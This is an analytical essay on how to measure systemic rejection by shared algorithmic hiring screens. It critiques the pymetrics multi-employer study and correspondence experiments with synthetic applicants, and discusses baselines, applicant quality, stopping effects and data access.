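The choice of baseline can change a result considerably. Suppose that four firms each rejected half their applicants, and that 15% of the people who applied to all four were rejected by all of them. If every applicant had the same 50% chance of rejection at each firm, independent decisions would leave about 6% rejected by all four, so the excess is almost nine percentage points. If half the applicants had a 70% chance of rejection at each firm and half had a 30% chance, independent decisions would leave about 12% rejected by all four, so the excess is less than three points. When applicants differ in this way, only the smaller excess could be an estimate of what the shared algorithm added, because the larger one includes the effect of those differences.

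| Baseline | What it allows for | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain independence | Each firm's rejection rate | Do rejections fall on the same people more often than if each firm had judged a different person? |
| Independence given applicant quality | Rejection rates and general differences between applicants | Do firms agree more than lasting differences between people would lead them to? |
| Independence given quality and fit | The same, plus suitability for a type of job | Do firms agree more than one would expect about people of this quality who apply for this type of work? |
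| Separate human recruiters | Everything that recruiters agree about, including their prejudices | Does the shared algorithm leave more people rejected everywhere than human screening would? |
| A different vendor for each firm | Quality, fit and the general effects of automated screening | How much systemic rejection comes from using the same vendor? |
| The same models with a new test for each application | Everything except the reuse of test results | How much systemic rejection comes from carrying one test result from firm to firm? |

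Researchers can calculate the plain independence baseline from a vendor's outcome records alone. To allow for quality or fit, they need information about applicants that does not come from the vendor's scores. For the human and separate-vendor baselines, they need decisions about comparable applicants made by recruiters or by other vendors' models. For the last baseline, they need data from people who have taken the same test more than once.

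## Studies of real applicants

Researchers have compared only one of these baselines, plain independence, with the outcomes of real applicants at many employers, using a single dataset, the pymetrics records. Bommasani and colleagues describe their study as the first to observe one vendor's live screening decisions across several employers.

### The dataset

The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at the 156 employers. The average employer hired for about 11 positions, and just over half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Most of the jobs were white-collar, although 12.67% of applications were for work as hand labourers and material movers. Each record gives the date, position, employer, model, score and recommendation, and a code unique to the applicant, so researchers can follow one person across employers without knowing who they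 are.

Before the analysis, the researchers removed models that pymetrics had only been testing, merged duplicate applications and dropped any that had no score. The count therefore probably excludes people who quit partway through the games, even though they didn't get the job either.

Pymetrics reuses game results for 330 days, so applicants cannot replay the games after practice or on a better day. Within that period, only the model can differ between applications. The training method may also make clients' decisions agree, because every classifier is trained on negative examples from the same pymetrics database. Someone who plays much like a typical person in that database could score poorly with many clients, even if those clients' employees have little in common.

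### How many people the models rejected everywhere

The models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten, from every position they applied to. Bommasani and colleagues found more systemic rejection than the independence baseline predicts at every number of applications (chi-squared = 18,481). Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for the public, gives the 10% figure but not the number of people it is based on.

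| Applications | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,837,952 | 84.2% |
| 2 | 368,192 | 10.9% |
| 3 | 101,518 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 35,712 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 14,851 | 0.4% |
| 6 to 9 | 12,500 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 522 | 0.02% |
| 11 or more | 885 | 0.03% |

Only 534,180 of the 3.4 million applicants therefore provide any evidence about repeated rejection, and more than two-thirds of those applied just twice. The 10% figure represents about 3,570 people, but the 4% figure represents only about 21, so the underlying rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 6%.

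Bommasani and colleagues plot the baselines for these groups without printing the numbers, but they can be roughly estimated. The average position rejected 41.8% of its applicants. If every position did the same and decisions were independent, 3.1% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten. The researchers also describe the pass rate as approximately 50%, which would put the baselines at 6.3% and 0.1%. The true baselines may be somewhat higher, because a mixture of strict and lenient positions raises the average. On these assumptions, the excess over the baseline at four applications is about four to seven percentage points, or 1,300 to 2,500 people. At ten applications, independent decisions would leave fewer than one person rejected by every position.

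Chance cannot explain the result for people with four applications. Even with a 50% rejection rate, independent decisions would produce about 2,230 systemic rejections, and random variation would typically change that number by only about 50. The chi-squared statistic is harder to interpret because it can be very sensitive to small groups. If people with ten applications formed a separate category, their 21 systemic rejections would add about 800 to the statistic, because the expected count under the baseline is only 0.5. Statisticians usually merge categories with such low expected counts for this reason.

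The systemic rejection rate falls as people apply more widely, and Bommasani and colleagues report that an exponential curve fits the decline well (R² = 0.984). However, the two percentages they print suggest that the percentage decline per extra application slows, from about 40% between one and four applications to about 14% between four and ten. The decline would slow like this if some people had a high chance of rejection at every position, either because they were weaker applicants or because the vendor's models consistently underrated them. It could also slow because people who apply ten times differ from those who apply four times.

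### Identical models and similar ones

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. They identified models by ID number, so they may have missed shared models that pymetrics had stored under several IDs.

Few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. The 156 employers form 12,090 pairs, of which only 1.2% shared a model. An applicant would have had to apply to both employers in such a pair, and to the positions that used the shared model, but most people applied only once. When people applied to two pymetrics clients, pymetrics usually fed the same game results into two different classifiers, which may have weighted them differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, is therefore wrong about most of these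 applicants in writing that they are "getting the same score, twice".

The same model could also assess an applicant twice at a single employer, because the 1,746 positions used only 555 models. This does not seem to have been very common. In a random sample of 939 applicants, which the researchers drew to compute simulated applications, an average of 1.23 different models had assessed each person, close to the average of 1.24 applications per person in the whole dataset. The sample is too small to rule out that a sizeable minority of repeat applications went to a model that had already assessed the applicant, but most of the excess probably comes from models that are similar but not identical.

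The study also counts positions rather than employers. If one bank turns someone down for four different jobs, the study counts that person as systemically rejected, although only one employer has rejected them. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how many of the 534,180 people with several applications had applied to more than one employer. An analysis limited to applications at different employers would address the concern about monoculture more directly.

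The reuse of game results may also contribute to the excess, and the records could help to isolate its effect. They include dates and cover four years, so some people must have applied again after their stored results expired. If two decisions about the same person agree much more often within 330 days than after, reuse probably contributes to the agreement. People who return after a year may have changed or may want a different kind of job, so an analyst would have to compare similar pairs of positions. Bommasani and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

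### What real applicants provide

Real applicants have their own lasting qualities, including some that no researcher would think to put on an invented résumé, and they choose where to apply. A software developer may send ten applications to technology companies and never be screened by the models for warehouse jobs, so the number of systemic rejections depends on which combinations of positions people apply for. Finally, real applicants go through the deployed screen with a job at stake. An invented applicant cannot play pymetrics' games, and volunteers in a laboratory might play them differently.

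These features make the count relevant to people looking for work but also harder to explain, because applicant quality, choice of position and the shared algorithm all affect the outcomes.

### From a low score to a rejection

The dataset records the model's recommendations, not recruiters' decisions. Bommasani and colleagues split every score at 0.5, as pymetrics advised, but not all clients saw the results split that way. Some saw a separate "highly recommend" category, which does not affect the count of rejections. Others saw applicants sorted into five tiers. If the tiers were equal fifths of the scale, the middle tier would run from 0.4 to 0.6, and these clients would have seen no division at 0.5.

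If recruiters interviewed one in five of the people with a "do not recommend", chosen at random, the share of four-time applicants rejected at all four positions would fall from 10% to about 4%, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The baseline would fall by the same factor, so the ratio between the two would stay the same, but fewer than half as many people would be rejected at all four.

The 10% figure also misses some rejections, because a recommendation only passes the applicant on to a recruiter, who may still reject them. Many people outside the 10% presumably got no interview either. The figure is best read as the share of four-time applicants whom the models recommended rejecting at every employer.

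### Applications that pymetrics never saw

Someone with four applications in the records may have sent forty in total. The rest could have gone to employers that used another vendor or none, or fallen outside the four years of data. The 84% who appear once may also have applied to many jobs. The number of recorded applications therefore measures how often a person encountered pymetrics, not how widely they searched.

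This limits what researchers can infer about unemployment from the rates. The rates measure how often pymetrics' models all rejected the same person, but a shared algorithm does less harm to someone with plenty of other places to apply than it would to someone in an industry where most large employers use one vendor. To know which situation applicants were in, researchers would need each person's full list of applications, like the records that Swiss job seekers keep for the employment office.

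### Choice of position and applicant quality

The baseline accounts for the rejection rate at each position a person applied to, but not for the strength of the other applicants. A position's rejection rate can be low because the model is lenient or because its applicants are strong. A weak applicant in a strong pool is more likely to be rejected than the position's rate suggests. If that person applies to four such positions, the baseline underestimates their risk of rejection at each one.

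People also tend to apply for similar jobs. Two clients hiring financial analysts may train their models on employees who play the games in similar ways, so their models would give an applicant the same result more often than two models chosen at random. If the employers would also have agreed about the applicant without pymetrics, the matching results reflect the applicant's fit for the job. In the simulated applications, none of the sampled applicants failed every model, which suggests that the choice of position matters a great deal.

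The larger gap is that Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicant quality beyond the games, and no measure of whether the models chose good employees. They acknowledge that this affects their finding about systemic rejection.

Agreement between human recruiters could produce a result of about the same size. In the experiment by Lerner and Bergman, the correlation between two recruiters' decisions was about 0.24. Suppose recruiters at separate firms agree to that extent and reject 42% of applicants on average. This would happen if, for example, half of the applicants had a 66% chance of rejection at each firm and the other half had an 18% chance. Of the people who applied to four firms, 9.5% would then be rejected by all four, which is very close to the 10% in the pymetrics data.

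The match is weaker at ten applications. With these two types of applicant, human recruiters would reject only 0.8% of people at every firm, compared with 4% in the data. If applicants' chances of rejection instead follow a beta distribution from 0 to 1, with the same average and correlation, the figures become 10.6% for four firms and 2.8% for ten. The ten-application group has only 522 people, so 2.8% is hard to distinguish from 4%.

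This shows that the amount of systemic rejection in the pymetrics records is not, by itself, a sign of an algorithm. Whether applicant quality caused the excess remains uncertain, because recruiters who read résumés may agree about different people from those the games exclude, and Lerner and Bergman's recruiters were judging engineers.

In an interview by Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Kathleen Creel said the study was the first time the researchers had been able to show the effect of a shared vendor in real hiring data. Her co-author Sarah Bana said in the same interview, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." Bana's description is more accurate because the study had no comparison group of similar people who applied to similar positions through different vendors.

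### When people stop applying

Even if every applicant were equally good and every decision were random, the records could still contain more systemic rejections than the baseline of independent decisions predicts. Applicants who get the job they want tend to stop applying, so those who continue have had more rejections than average.

Suppose 400 people apply to one firm, which rejects half of them at random. Of the 200 it recommends, 100 stop looking. The other 300 apply to a second firm, which also rejects half at random.

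| Result at the first firm | Apply to the second firm | Second firm rejects | Second firm recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Recommended | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 150 |

Of the 300 people who apply to both firms, 100 (33%) are rejected by both. Each firm rejects half of its applicants, so an analyst who multiplies those rates gets a baseline of 25% and finds an excess of eight percentage points, even though the firms share nothing and the applicants are interchangeable.

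The excess disappears if the analyst uses the rejection rates among the 300 people who applied twice. The first firm rejected two-thirds of them and the second rejected half, so the baseline is 33.3%, the same as the observed rate. The correction is exact here because everyone applied to the firms in the same order. If half the people had started with the other firm, each firm would have rejected 58.3% of those who applied twice, and the baseline would be 34.0%, slightly above the observed rate.

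The effect could be large in data like those from pymetrics. Suppose there are many firms, every decision is a coin toss, and 20% of people apply again after a rejection, compared with 10% after a recommendation. About 85% of people then apply only once, which is similar to the share in the pymetrics records.

| Applications | Baseline from all applicants' rejection rates | Rejected by every firm |
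|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

People are twice as likely to continue applying after a rejection as after a recommendation, and at four applications this alone produces more systemic rejection than Bommasani and colleagues observed.

The rate of double rejection can also fall because of when people stop applying. If 75% of people apply again after a rejection and 50% after a recommendation, only 20% of those with exactly two applications have two rejections, below the 25% baseline, because many of them stopped when the second firm recommended them. With these figures, however, far fewer than 84% of people would apply only once.

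Nobody has measured how strongly pymetrics' recommendations influenced whether people applied again. Applicants may never have learned what the model recommended, and a recruiter may have rejected someone it recommended. Some people also send several applications in the same week, before they have any results. An analyst could study these applications separately, because any excess over the independent baseline among them could not be explained by people who stopped applying after getting a result. The pymetrics records contain the dates needed for that check.

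### Whose rejection rates go into the baseline

The effect of stopping on the published result depends on whose rejection rates Bommasani and colleagues used. Their formula averages over the people who made a given number of applications, which would remove most of the problem. But their verbal explanation says that firms keep "their same rejection rates", which sounds more like the rates for all applicants. The general version of the formula, for people who apply to different positions, does not show which rates they used.

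Their reanalysis of synthetic applications suggests that they calculated the baseline from a wider group of applicants. For applicants with one application, they report a baseline of 76.0% and an observed rate of 75.5%. If they had calculated the baseline from those applicants alone, the two figures would be identical. Their other baselines for the synthetic data are successive powers of 76%, so they appear to have used one overall rejection rate for every group. They may have treated the pymetrics data differently.

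Toups and colleagues used the same kind of baseline to study commercial AI services. They did not have this problem because every service classified every example, so each failure rate covered the same cases. In hiring, outcomes exist only for the positions people choose to apply for, so rejection rates can cover different applicants.

Taking the rates from each application group would also be imperfect. With ten applications each, 522 people account for only 5,220 applications, or about three for each of the 1,746 positions. If only one of them applied to a position, the position's rejection rate in that group would be 0% or 100%, depending on that person's result. The baseline would then partly reproduce the outcomes it should be compared with.

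Grouping applicants by number of applications could also hide a real effect of the shared algorithm. If pymetrics' models consistently underrate someone, that person is rejected repeatedly, keeps applying and ends up in a group with many applications. This raises the group's rejection rates and therefore the baseline. The excess over the baseline can thus be too small when calculated with group rates and too large when calculated with rates from all applicants. Reporting both would show how much the choice matters.

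### One vendor, one kind of test

Pymetrics stores game results for 330 days, which could make systemic rejection more common than with résumés, which applicants can rewrite between applications. But it usually trains a separate model for each client, which could make systemic rejection less common, since a vendor that sold everyone the same model would presumably produce more agreement. Bommasani and colleagues warn that games may work quite differently from résumé screening and that their findings may not apply to other vendors.

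The records also end in 2022, and Stanford HAI notes that vendors are now building tools with language models and agents. In addition, pymetrics chose to share its data, and a vendor willing to do that may differ from those that refuse, though it is hard to say in which direction.

### Why one employer's records are not enough

According to Bommasani and colleagues, most earlier research on algorithmic hiring used data from public job sites such as Indeed and LinkedIn. Other researchers have studied a single firm's records. Bana told Smith that she had seen papers on one firm's use of a hiring tool, and a few that covered one to three positions. Unlike the pymetrics study, some of those studies could use experiments or near-experiments within the firm. For example, an employer can interview a random selection of applicants regardless of their scores and see how well they do. Bana recommends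 that employers do this regularly to find out whom their algorithms are screening out.

Such an experiment could show that a screen rejects good candidates, which the pymetrics records cannot. But when a rejected applicant applies to another company, the first employer cannot tell whether that company uses the same vendor or also rejects them. Researchers could calculate a systemic rejection rate from many such studies only if they could link applicants between them.

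### Access to the data

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records under an agreement between their university and pymetrics. The company could not veto or edit the research, but it had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could require the removal of confidential information. It could delay publication by up to 30 more days if it wanted to file a patent application. If the findings were negative, it could begin to fix the problems and have the publication mention its efforts.

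The agreement was stricter about the data. The researchers could not share the records without the company's consent, and they had to delete them within 24 hours of the end of the term. Their access ran until 31 December 2025, and the paper is marked as received on 13 January 2026. Unless the company agreed to an extension, the researchers could not run new analyses of the records to answer questions from reviewers or readers.

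Bommasani and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can examine the method. But without the records, they cannot reproduce the pymetrics results or test the alternatives discussed here, such as counting only different employers, separating applications by date or changing whose rejection rates are used in the baseline.

A replication would need a new agreement with Harver, which acquired pymetrics in 2022, or with another vendor. Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment on the study. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings may discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms.

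## Studies of synthetic applicants

Researchers cannot use the pymetrics records to isolate the effect of the shared algorithm, because the applicants differed in quality, chose where to apply and could stop applying at any time. In a correspondence study, researchers control all of this because they invent the applicants. Social scientists mostly use the method to detect discrimination, and *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries. Measuring systemic rejection is a newer use, and it requires applicants who each apply to several employers, which most discrimination studies did not need.

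### Why researchers randomise names

When employers call back fewer Black applicants than white applicants whose records look similar, they may be discriminating, or they may have seen something in the applications that the records leave out. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) ruled out the second explanation with a design that later studies followed.

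Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. They adapted these from the résumés of real job seekers, using Boston résumés in Chicago and vice versa, and changed the schools and employers to match. Each advertisement usually received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. The stronger ones had, for example, a little more experience or fewer gaps between jobs. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not recognise them as Black names, although both are much more common among Black Americans.

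Résumés with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and résumés with Black names about one for every 15. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the two groups of résumés had the same work histories and addresses on average. Any remaining differences were accidental, and such differences shrink as the number of applications grows. The gap in callbacks must therefore be an effect of the names. The same reasoning applies to any other signal that researchers assign at random, such as age or a degree.

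Before this, researchers often ran audit studies, in which they sent trained actors to job interviews. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that no two actors match in everything an employer might notice. The actors also knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. Written applications avoid both problems.

Randomisation lets researchers estimate the average effect of a signal across many applications by comparing one group of applications with another, so they don't need to follow any applicant from employer to employer.

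### 83,000 applications to 108 companies

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) studied whether discrimination is spread across most large companies or concentrated in a few, which required testing each company many times. They started with the Fortune 500, treated brands with their own hiring websites as separate companies, and kept 108 that regularly advertised entry-level jobs in many parts of the country. These companies employed about 15 million people.

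The researchers aimed to send each company 1,000 applications, eight for each of 125 jobs in different counties. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a Black name and one with a white name, and waited a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. Some vacancies closed early and some companies missed one or more of the five waves, so they ended up sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. The experiment ran from October 2019 to April 2021, with a break of several months at the start of the pandemic.

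The researchers assembled each application from randomly chosen parts. The first name conveyed sex as well as race, and the date of birth implied an age between 22 and 58. Half the applicants had an associate degree, a two-year college qualification. From the second wave on, some résumés also listed preferred pronouns or membership of an LGBTQ, political or academic club at high school. The high school, the two or three previous jobs with nearby employers and the résumé layout were also random. When a company required a personality test, the researchers filled it in with answers that would pass.

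Companies tried to contact 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, of which no more than about one should be a false alarm. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

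### From applications to composite applicants

To count systemic rejections in these data, Bommasani and colleagues needed outcomes for the same person at several companies, but each résumé generally went to only one job. They therefore grouped applications that matched on eleven attributes and treated each group as one composite applicant. The attributes were first name, last name, race, gender, being over 40, having an associate degree, the three kinds of club, gender-neutral pronouns and pronouns matching the applicant's gender.

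The applications within a composite differed in previous jobs, high school and layout as well as home address, although Bommasani and colleagues describe them as the same résumé with a different home address. A composite could be a cashier in one application and a restaurant host in another.

Composite applicants avoid two of the problems with the pymetrics records. Kline and colleagues never used the same full name twice at one company, so every application in a composite went to a different employer. A synthetic applicant also does not stop applying after a positive response, so the number of applications does not depend on the outcomes.

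| Applications | Rejected by every company | Independence baseline | Composite applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 76.0% | 8,209 |
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.7% | 3,105 |
| 3 | 41.6% | 43.8% | 1,070 |
| 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% | 318 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% | 124 |
| 15 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 375 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 218 |

The observed rates are close to the baseline, some above it and some below. Across all group sizes, from one application to 25, the chi-squared statistic is 20.05 (p = 0.69). If the companies' decisions were independent, chance would produce a deviation at least this large 69% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the baseline accurately predicts systemic rejection in this experiment, whereas at pymetrics they found more systemic rejection than the baseline predicts.

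The baseline column uses a pooled rejection rate of about 76%. Pooling could create a false excess among real applicants, but it doesn't here because names went to companies at random. Suppose half the companies reject 60% of applicants and the other half reject 92%. If each applicant goes to two companies at random and the decisions are independent, the average chance of two rejections is 0.76², or about 57.8%.

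Oddly, the number of composites falls from 8,209 with one application to 21 with six or seven, then rises to 417 with seventeen. This is probably because nearly a quarter of the applications mentioned a club or pronouns, which divided them into many small groups, while the rest fell into large ones. If so, nearly all the composites with four applications had a club or pronouns, and nearly all those with ten or more had neither.

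Differences between waves could explain part of the shortfall at four applications. Applications listed clubs and pronouns only from the second wave on, and companies contacted more applicants in the later waves, especially the last. Given the wave effects that Kline and colleagues report, the rejection rate for these applications should have been about 75%, which would lower the baseline from 33.3% to about 32%. Chance could easily account for the remaining three percentage points.

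### What the test could detect

Firms that decide separately exceed the baseline only if applicants differ in ways that persist across applications. Composites can differ this way only in the eleven attributes, because everything else was random in each application. Of these attributes, race has the clearest effect.

Take a racial gap of 2.1 points around an average rejection rate of 76%. Applicants with Black names then have a 77.05% chance of rejection at each company, and applicants with white names a 74.95% chance. The share rejected by all four of four companies is

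(0.7705⁴ + 0.7495⁴) / 2 = 33.40%,

compared with a baseline of 0.76⁴, or 33.36%. The racial gap therefore adds about 0.04 percentage points.

With 318 composites, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 318), or about 2.6 points, nearly 70 times the expected effect. It would take about six million composites with four applications each for the expected effect to be as large as two standard errors.

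The other attributes add little to the chance of repeated rejection. Being over 40 lowered the contact rate by only 0.6 points, and the degree had no detectable effect. Variation between companies doesn't add to it either, because only a disadvantage that an applicant carries from company to company makes repeated rejection more likely. A man's name was a disadvantage at some companies and an advantage at others, so it made little difference to the chance of being rejected by every company in a random set.

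Using all 25 group sizes at once makes the test more sensitive, but not nearly sensitive enough. By a rough calculation, it would still have missed a racial gap of ten points, almost five times the real one, about half the time.

The test would have detected differences in quality among the composites if there had been any. If the composites had been of two equally common types, and companies had agreed about them as much as Lerner and Bergman's recruiters agreed about engineers, about 49% of those with four applications would have had four rejections, which is 15 points, or almost six standard errors, above the baseline. The results therefore fit the baseline well mostly because the researchers gave each composite new work experience for every application, which removed the main reason for employers to agree.

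The same problem makes a shared algorithm hard to detect. If all 108 companies used one screening model that scored only work history, a composite would still have a different work history each time, so its scores would be unrelated and its outcomes would fit the independence baseline. The test would detect such a model only if the model reacted strongly to names, ages or the other attributes that stayed the same. The result is therefore consistent with the companies sharing no algorithm, but also with all of them using the same one.

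A correspondence study could avoid this by sending each invented person's résumé, unchanged, to many employers in one city. The researchers could then see whether employers agreed about each applicant. To attribute any agreement to an algorithm, they would still need to know which vendor each employer used.

### What a name conveys

Randomisation shows that a name has an effect, but not what employers infer from it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* notes that a name can also signal education, income and citizenship. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing callback rates for each first name with the education of mothers who had given their babies that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names associated with the same race and sex. A composite keeps its name, so if employers did judge names by social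 class, some composites would have a lasting disadvantage, though these checks suggest it would be small.

Heckman and Siegelman raised a subtler problem, which also applies to written applications. Even if employers think two groups are equally good on average, they may find one group harder to predict. Suppose the chance of a callback equals the employer's estimate of the chance that an applicant is good enough for the job. The employer applies the same standard to groups A and B, but believes that the spread of ability around what the résumé indicates is 1.5 times as wide in B as in A.

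| Résumé, relative to the standard | Callback rate, group A | Callback rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below | 16% | 25% |
| ½ unit below | 31% | 37% |
| 1 unit above | 84% | 75% |

With weak résumés, the employer seems to favour group B, because its applicants are less predictable and so have a better chance of being good enough. With strong résumés, the employer seems to favour group A. A study that used only weak or only strong résumés would report discrimination against one group or the other, although the employer has the same standard and the same average opinion of both groups.

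In 2012, David Neumark published a method of correcting for this difference in spread. It uses résumés of varying quality, because callbacks respond less to quality when employers are less certain about a group. In the example, the callback rates for the two weaker résumés convert back to distances on the normal curve of −1 and −0.5 for group A, and −0.67 and −0.33 for group B. The gap between the two résumés is 1.5 times as large for A, which implies that the spread is 1.5 times as large for B. Multiplying B's figures by 1.5 makes them identical to A's, so the corrected figures show no discrimination. The method assumes that employers value the improvement in the résumé equally in both groups.

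Bertrand and Mullainathan's stronger and weaker résumés provide the kind of variation the correction needs. Among résumés with white names, the stronger ones received nearly 30% more callbacks than the weaker ones, but the benefit was smaller among those with Black names. The smaller benefit might reflect discrimination against well-qualified Black applicants, greater uncertainty about them, or both. The 2022 experiment is less useful for the correction because the associate degree made no detectable difference to contact rates.

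The dispute matters little for systemic rejection, because even a racial gap twice as large as the estimate would raise the share of composites rejected by four companies by only about 0.15 percentage points.

### What a missing callback means

Kline and colleagues counted an application as unsuccessful if nobody tried to contact the applicant within 30 days. This could happen because the applicant failed an automated screen, a recruiter read the application and turned it down, the employer had already filled the job, or the employer had not yet reached the application.

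In *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) hired 54 professional recruiters to judge 16 invented applications each for a software engineering job, and randomly varied details of both the applicants and the hiring manager. The recruiters' decisions depended about two-thirds on how they expected the employer to respond and one-third on how they expected the candidate to respond, for instance by turning down an offer. A recruiter may therefore pass over someone who seems too good to accept the job, so a callback is not a pure measure of how good an employer thinks an applicant is.

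The recruiters also expected the same candidate to do well with some hiring managers and badly with others. If they were right, employers who decide independently would agree less than if they all ranked candidates the same way. But the study measured what recruiters expected of employers, so it can't replace a count of real decisions.

### Jobs and tests that invented people cannot reach

Knowledge at Wharton's *Uncovering Hiring Bias* points out that fake résumés limit which industries and positions researchers can study. Kline and colleagues chose entry-level jobs with online forms that were easy to complete. A senior post may require references, a professional network or a record that an employer can look up, which an invented person doesn't have.

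Screening tests are a greater obstacle to studying shared algorithms. Kline and colleagues gave passing answers to every personality test, so the tests would not stop their applicants. This made sense in a study of discrimination by race and age, but it removed a stage at which one vendor's test could have rejected the same person at several companies.

Games like those of pymetrics are even harder to study with synthetic applicants, because the score would reflect the reactions and attitude to risk of the research assistant who played them. Recorded interviews have a similar problem, since they need a face or at least a voice. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) therefore used more than 3,000 real job applicants in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on recorded interviews and AI assessment. They could randomise which kind of interview each applicant had, but not the applicant's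 abilities.

### Experiments without deception

Correspondence studies also deceive employers, who spend time on people who do not exist. *Incentivized Resume Rating* (Kessler, Low and Sullivan, 2019) proposed an alternative in which employers rate résumés they know are hypothetical, and the researchers use the ratings to match the employers with real job seekers. Employers have a reason to answer honestly because careless ratings would bring them unsuitable candidates. In the first trial, the employers were recruiting students about to graduate from the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers asked separately how much an employer wanted each candidate and how likely the candidate was to accept an offer, which a callback does not separate.

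Researchers could use this method to study agreement between employers by showing the same complete résumé to dozens of them and counting how often all of them rated it poorly. There would be no risk of someone noticing a duplicate application. The results could provide the baseline of separate human recruiters that studies of a shared algorithm lack. The method could not measure the algorithm's own effect, because the employers' staff rate the résumés directly, without screening software.

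### Which employers screen by machine

Even if the invented applicants were perfect, researchers would not know how each employer made its decision. Of the 108 companies, 83 used hiring websites run by outside providers, and nine of these providers served more than one company in the experiment. Some of the companies may therefore have shared screening software. However, a provider's website may only collect forms, and a company can use a separate vendor for tests. For its report *Essential Work*, the non-profit group Upturn applied to 15 large employers of hourly workers around Washington, D.C., and found both traditional methods and algorithmic ones, including psychometric tests.

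Bommasani and colleagues assume that some of the 108 companies used algorithms and others did not, and that the ones that did probably had different vendors. They also think there was little overlap with pymetrics. These assumptions are plausible, but the data are not enough to check them.

Kline and colleagues tested whether discrimination was related to the website provider. The racial gap had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across providers, compared with 1.9 across companies. These figures imply that providers explain about 10% of the variation between companies. Kline and colleagues calculate 0.1%, which appears to be a slip in the units. Industry explains more than half. But this comparison cannot show whether companies with the same provider rejected the same applicants, because two companies could have the same racial gap and still contact entirely different people.

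Recent experiments on AI in hiring mostly avoid the problem by leaving out real employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) and a study by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) test language models directly on invented applications. In *Can AI Adoption Mitigate LGBTQ-Induced Discrimination in Hiring?*, Wu and Zhang (2025) registered a two-part study in China. One part uses sets of three matched fictitious résumés for various jobs, and the other examines how AI affects the decisions of people acting as personnel staff.

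*The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring*, a proposal funded by the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, would use real vacancies to find out which employers screen by machine. The researchers plan to apply for thousands of jobs and hide the text of the job advertisement in half of the résumés, where software can read it but a person would not see it. If an employer's software looks for a close match with the advertisement, these résumés should get more callbacks, whereas a human reader would treat both versions alike. The comparison would have to combine many applications, since a single callback could be due to chance. It could show where software influences the outcome, but researchers would need another source to find out whether two employers use the same vendor.

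## What the comparison of real and synthetic applicants shows

Among pymetrics' real applicants there was more systemic rejection than the independence baseline predicts, and among the synthetic applicants there was about as much as it predicts. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess "may be a distinctive feature of centralized algorithmic assessment systems", in which one provider's models evaluate everybody. To get from there to a claim about cause, one has to accept three premises:

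1. One vendor's models reject more real applicants from every position than the baseline predicts.
2. Employers with no common screen reject synthetic applicants from every position about as often as the baseline predicts.
3. The two datasets do not differ in any other way that affects the fit with the baseline.

If all three claims hold, the shared algorithm causes the excess. The excess among real applicants is well enough supported to accept. Its size depends on whose rejection rates are used to calculate the baseline, but chance cannot explain it.

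### What a match with the baseline means

The results for synthetic applicants do match the baseline of independent decisions, but this match can't show how separate employers treat people, which is what the argument needs. Bommasani and colleagues built each composite applicant from applications that shared a name and a few other details but had different work histories. Four applications from one composite are therefore closer to four people with the same name than to one person applying four times. In the independence baseline, each firm also sees a different person, so the composites nearly reproduce that setup.

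One could do the same with the pymetrics records by grouping people by race and sex, then counting, for example, four Asian women who each applied once, to four different positions, as one applicant with four applications. Hardly anything about an applicant would then carry over from one decision to the next, so the excess would almost vanish. Judging by the overall selection rates, which run from 52.5% for Black applicants to 58.3% for white applicants, the racial differences would leave an excess of about a tenth of a percentage point at four applications, even though pymetrics made every decision. Grouping applications this way therefore produces a match with the baseline whether or not the employers use the same screening algorithm.

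The synthetic data are still useful for checking the arithmetic, because they show that the calculation does not create an excess when applicants have almost no lasting characteristics. But Bommasani and colleagues also present the experiment as support for the validity of the baseline, as though separate employers would produce that rate with real people too. The evidence on human recruiters suggests that they would not, since recruiters agree about applicants to some extent without any contact with each other.

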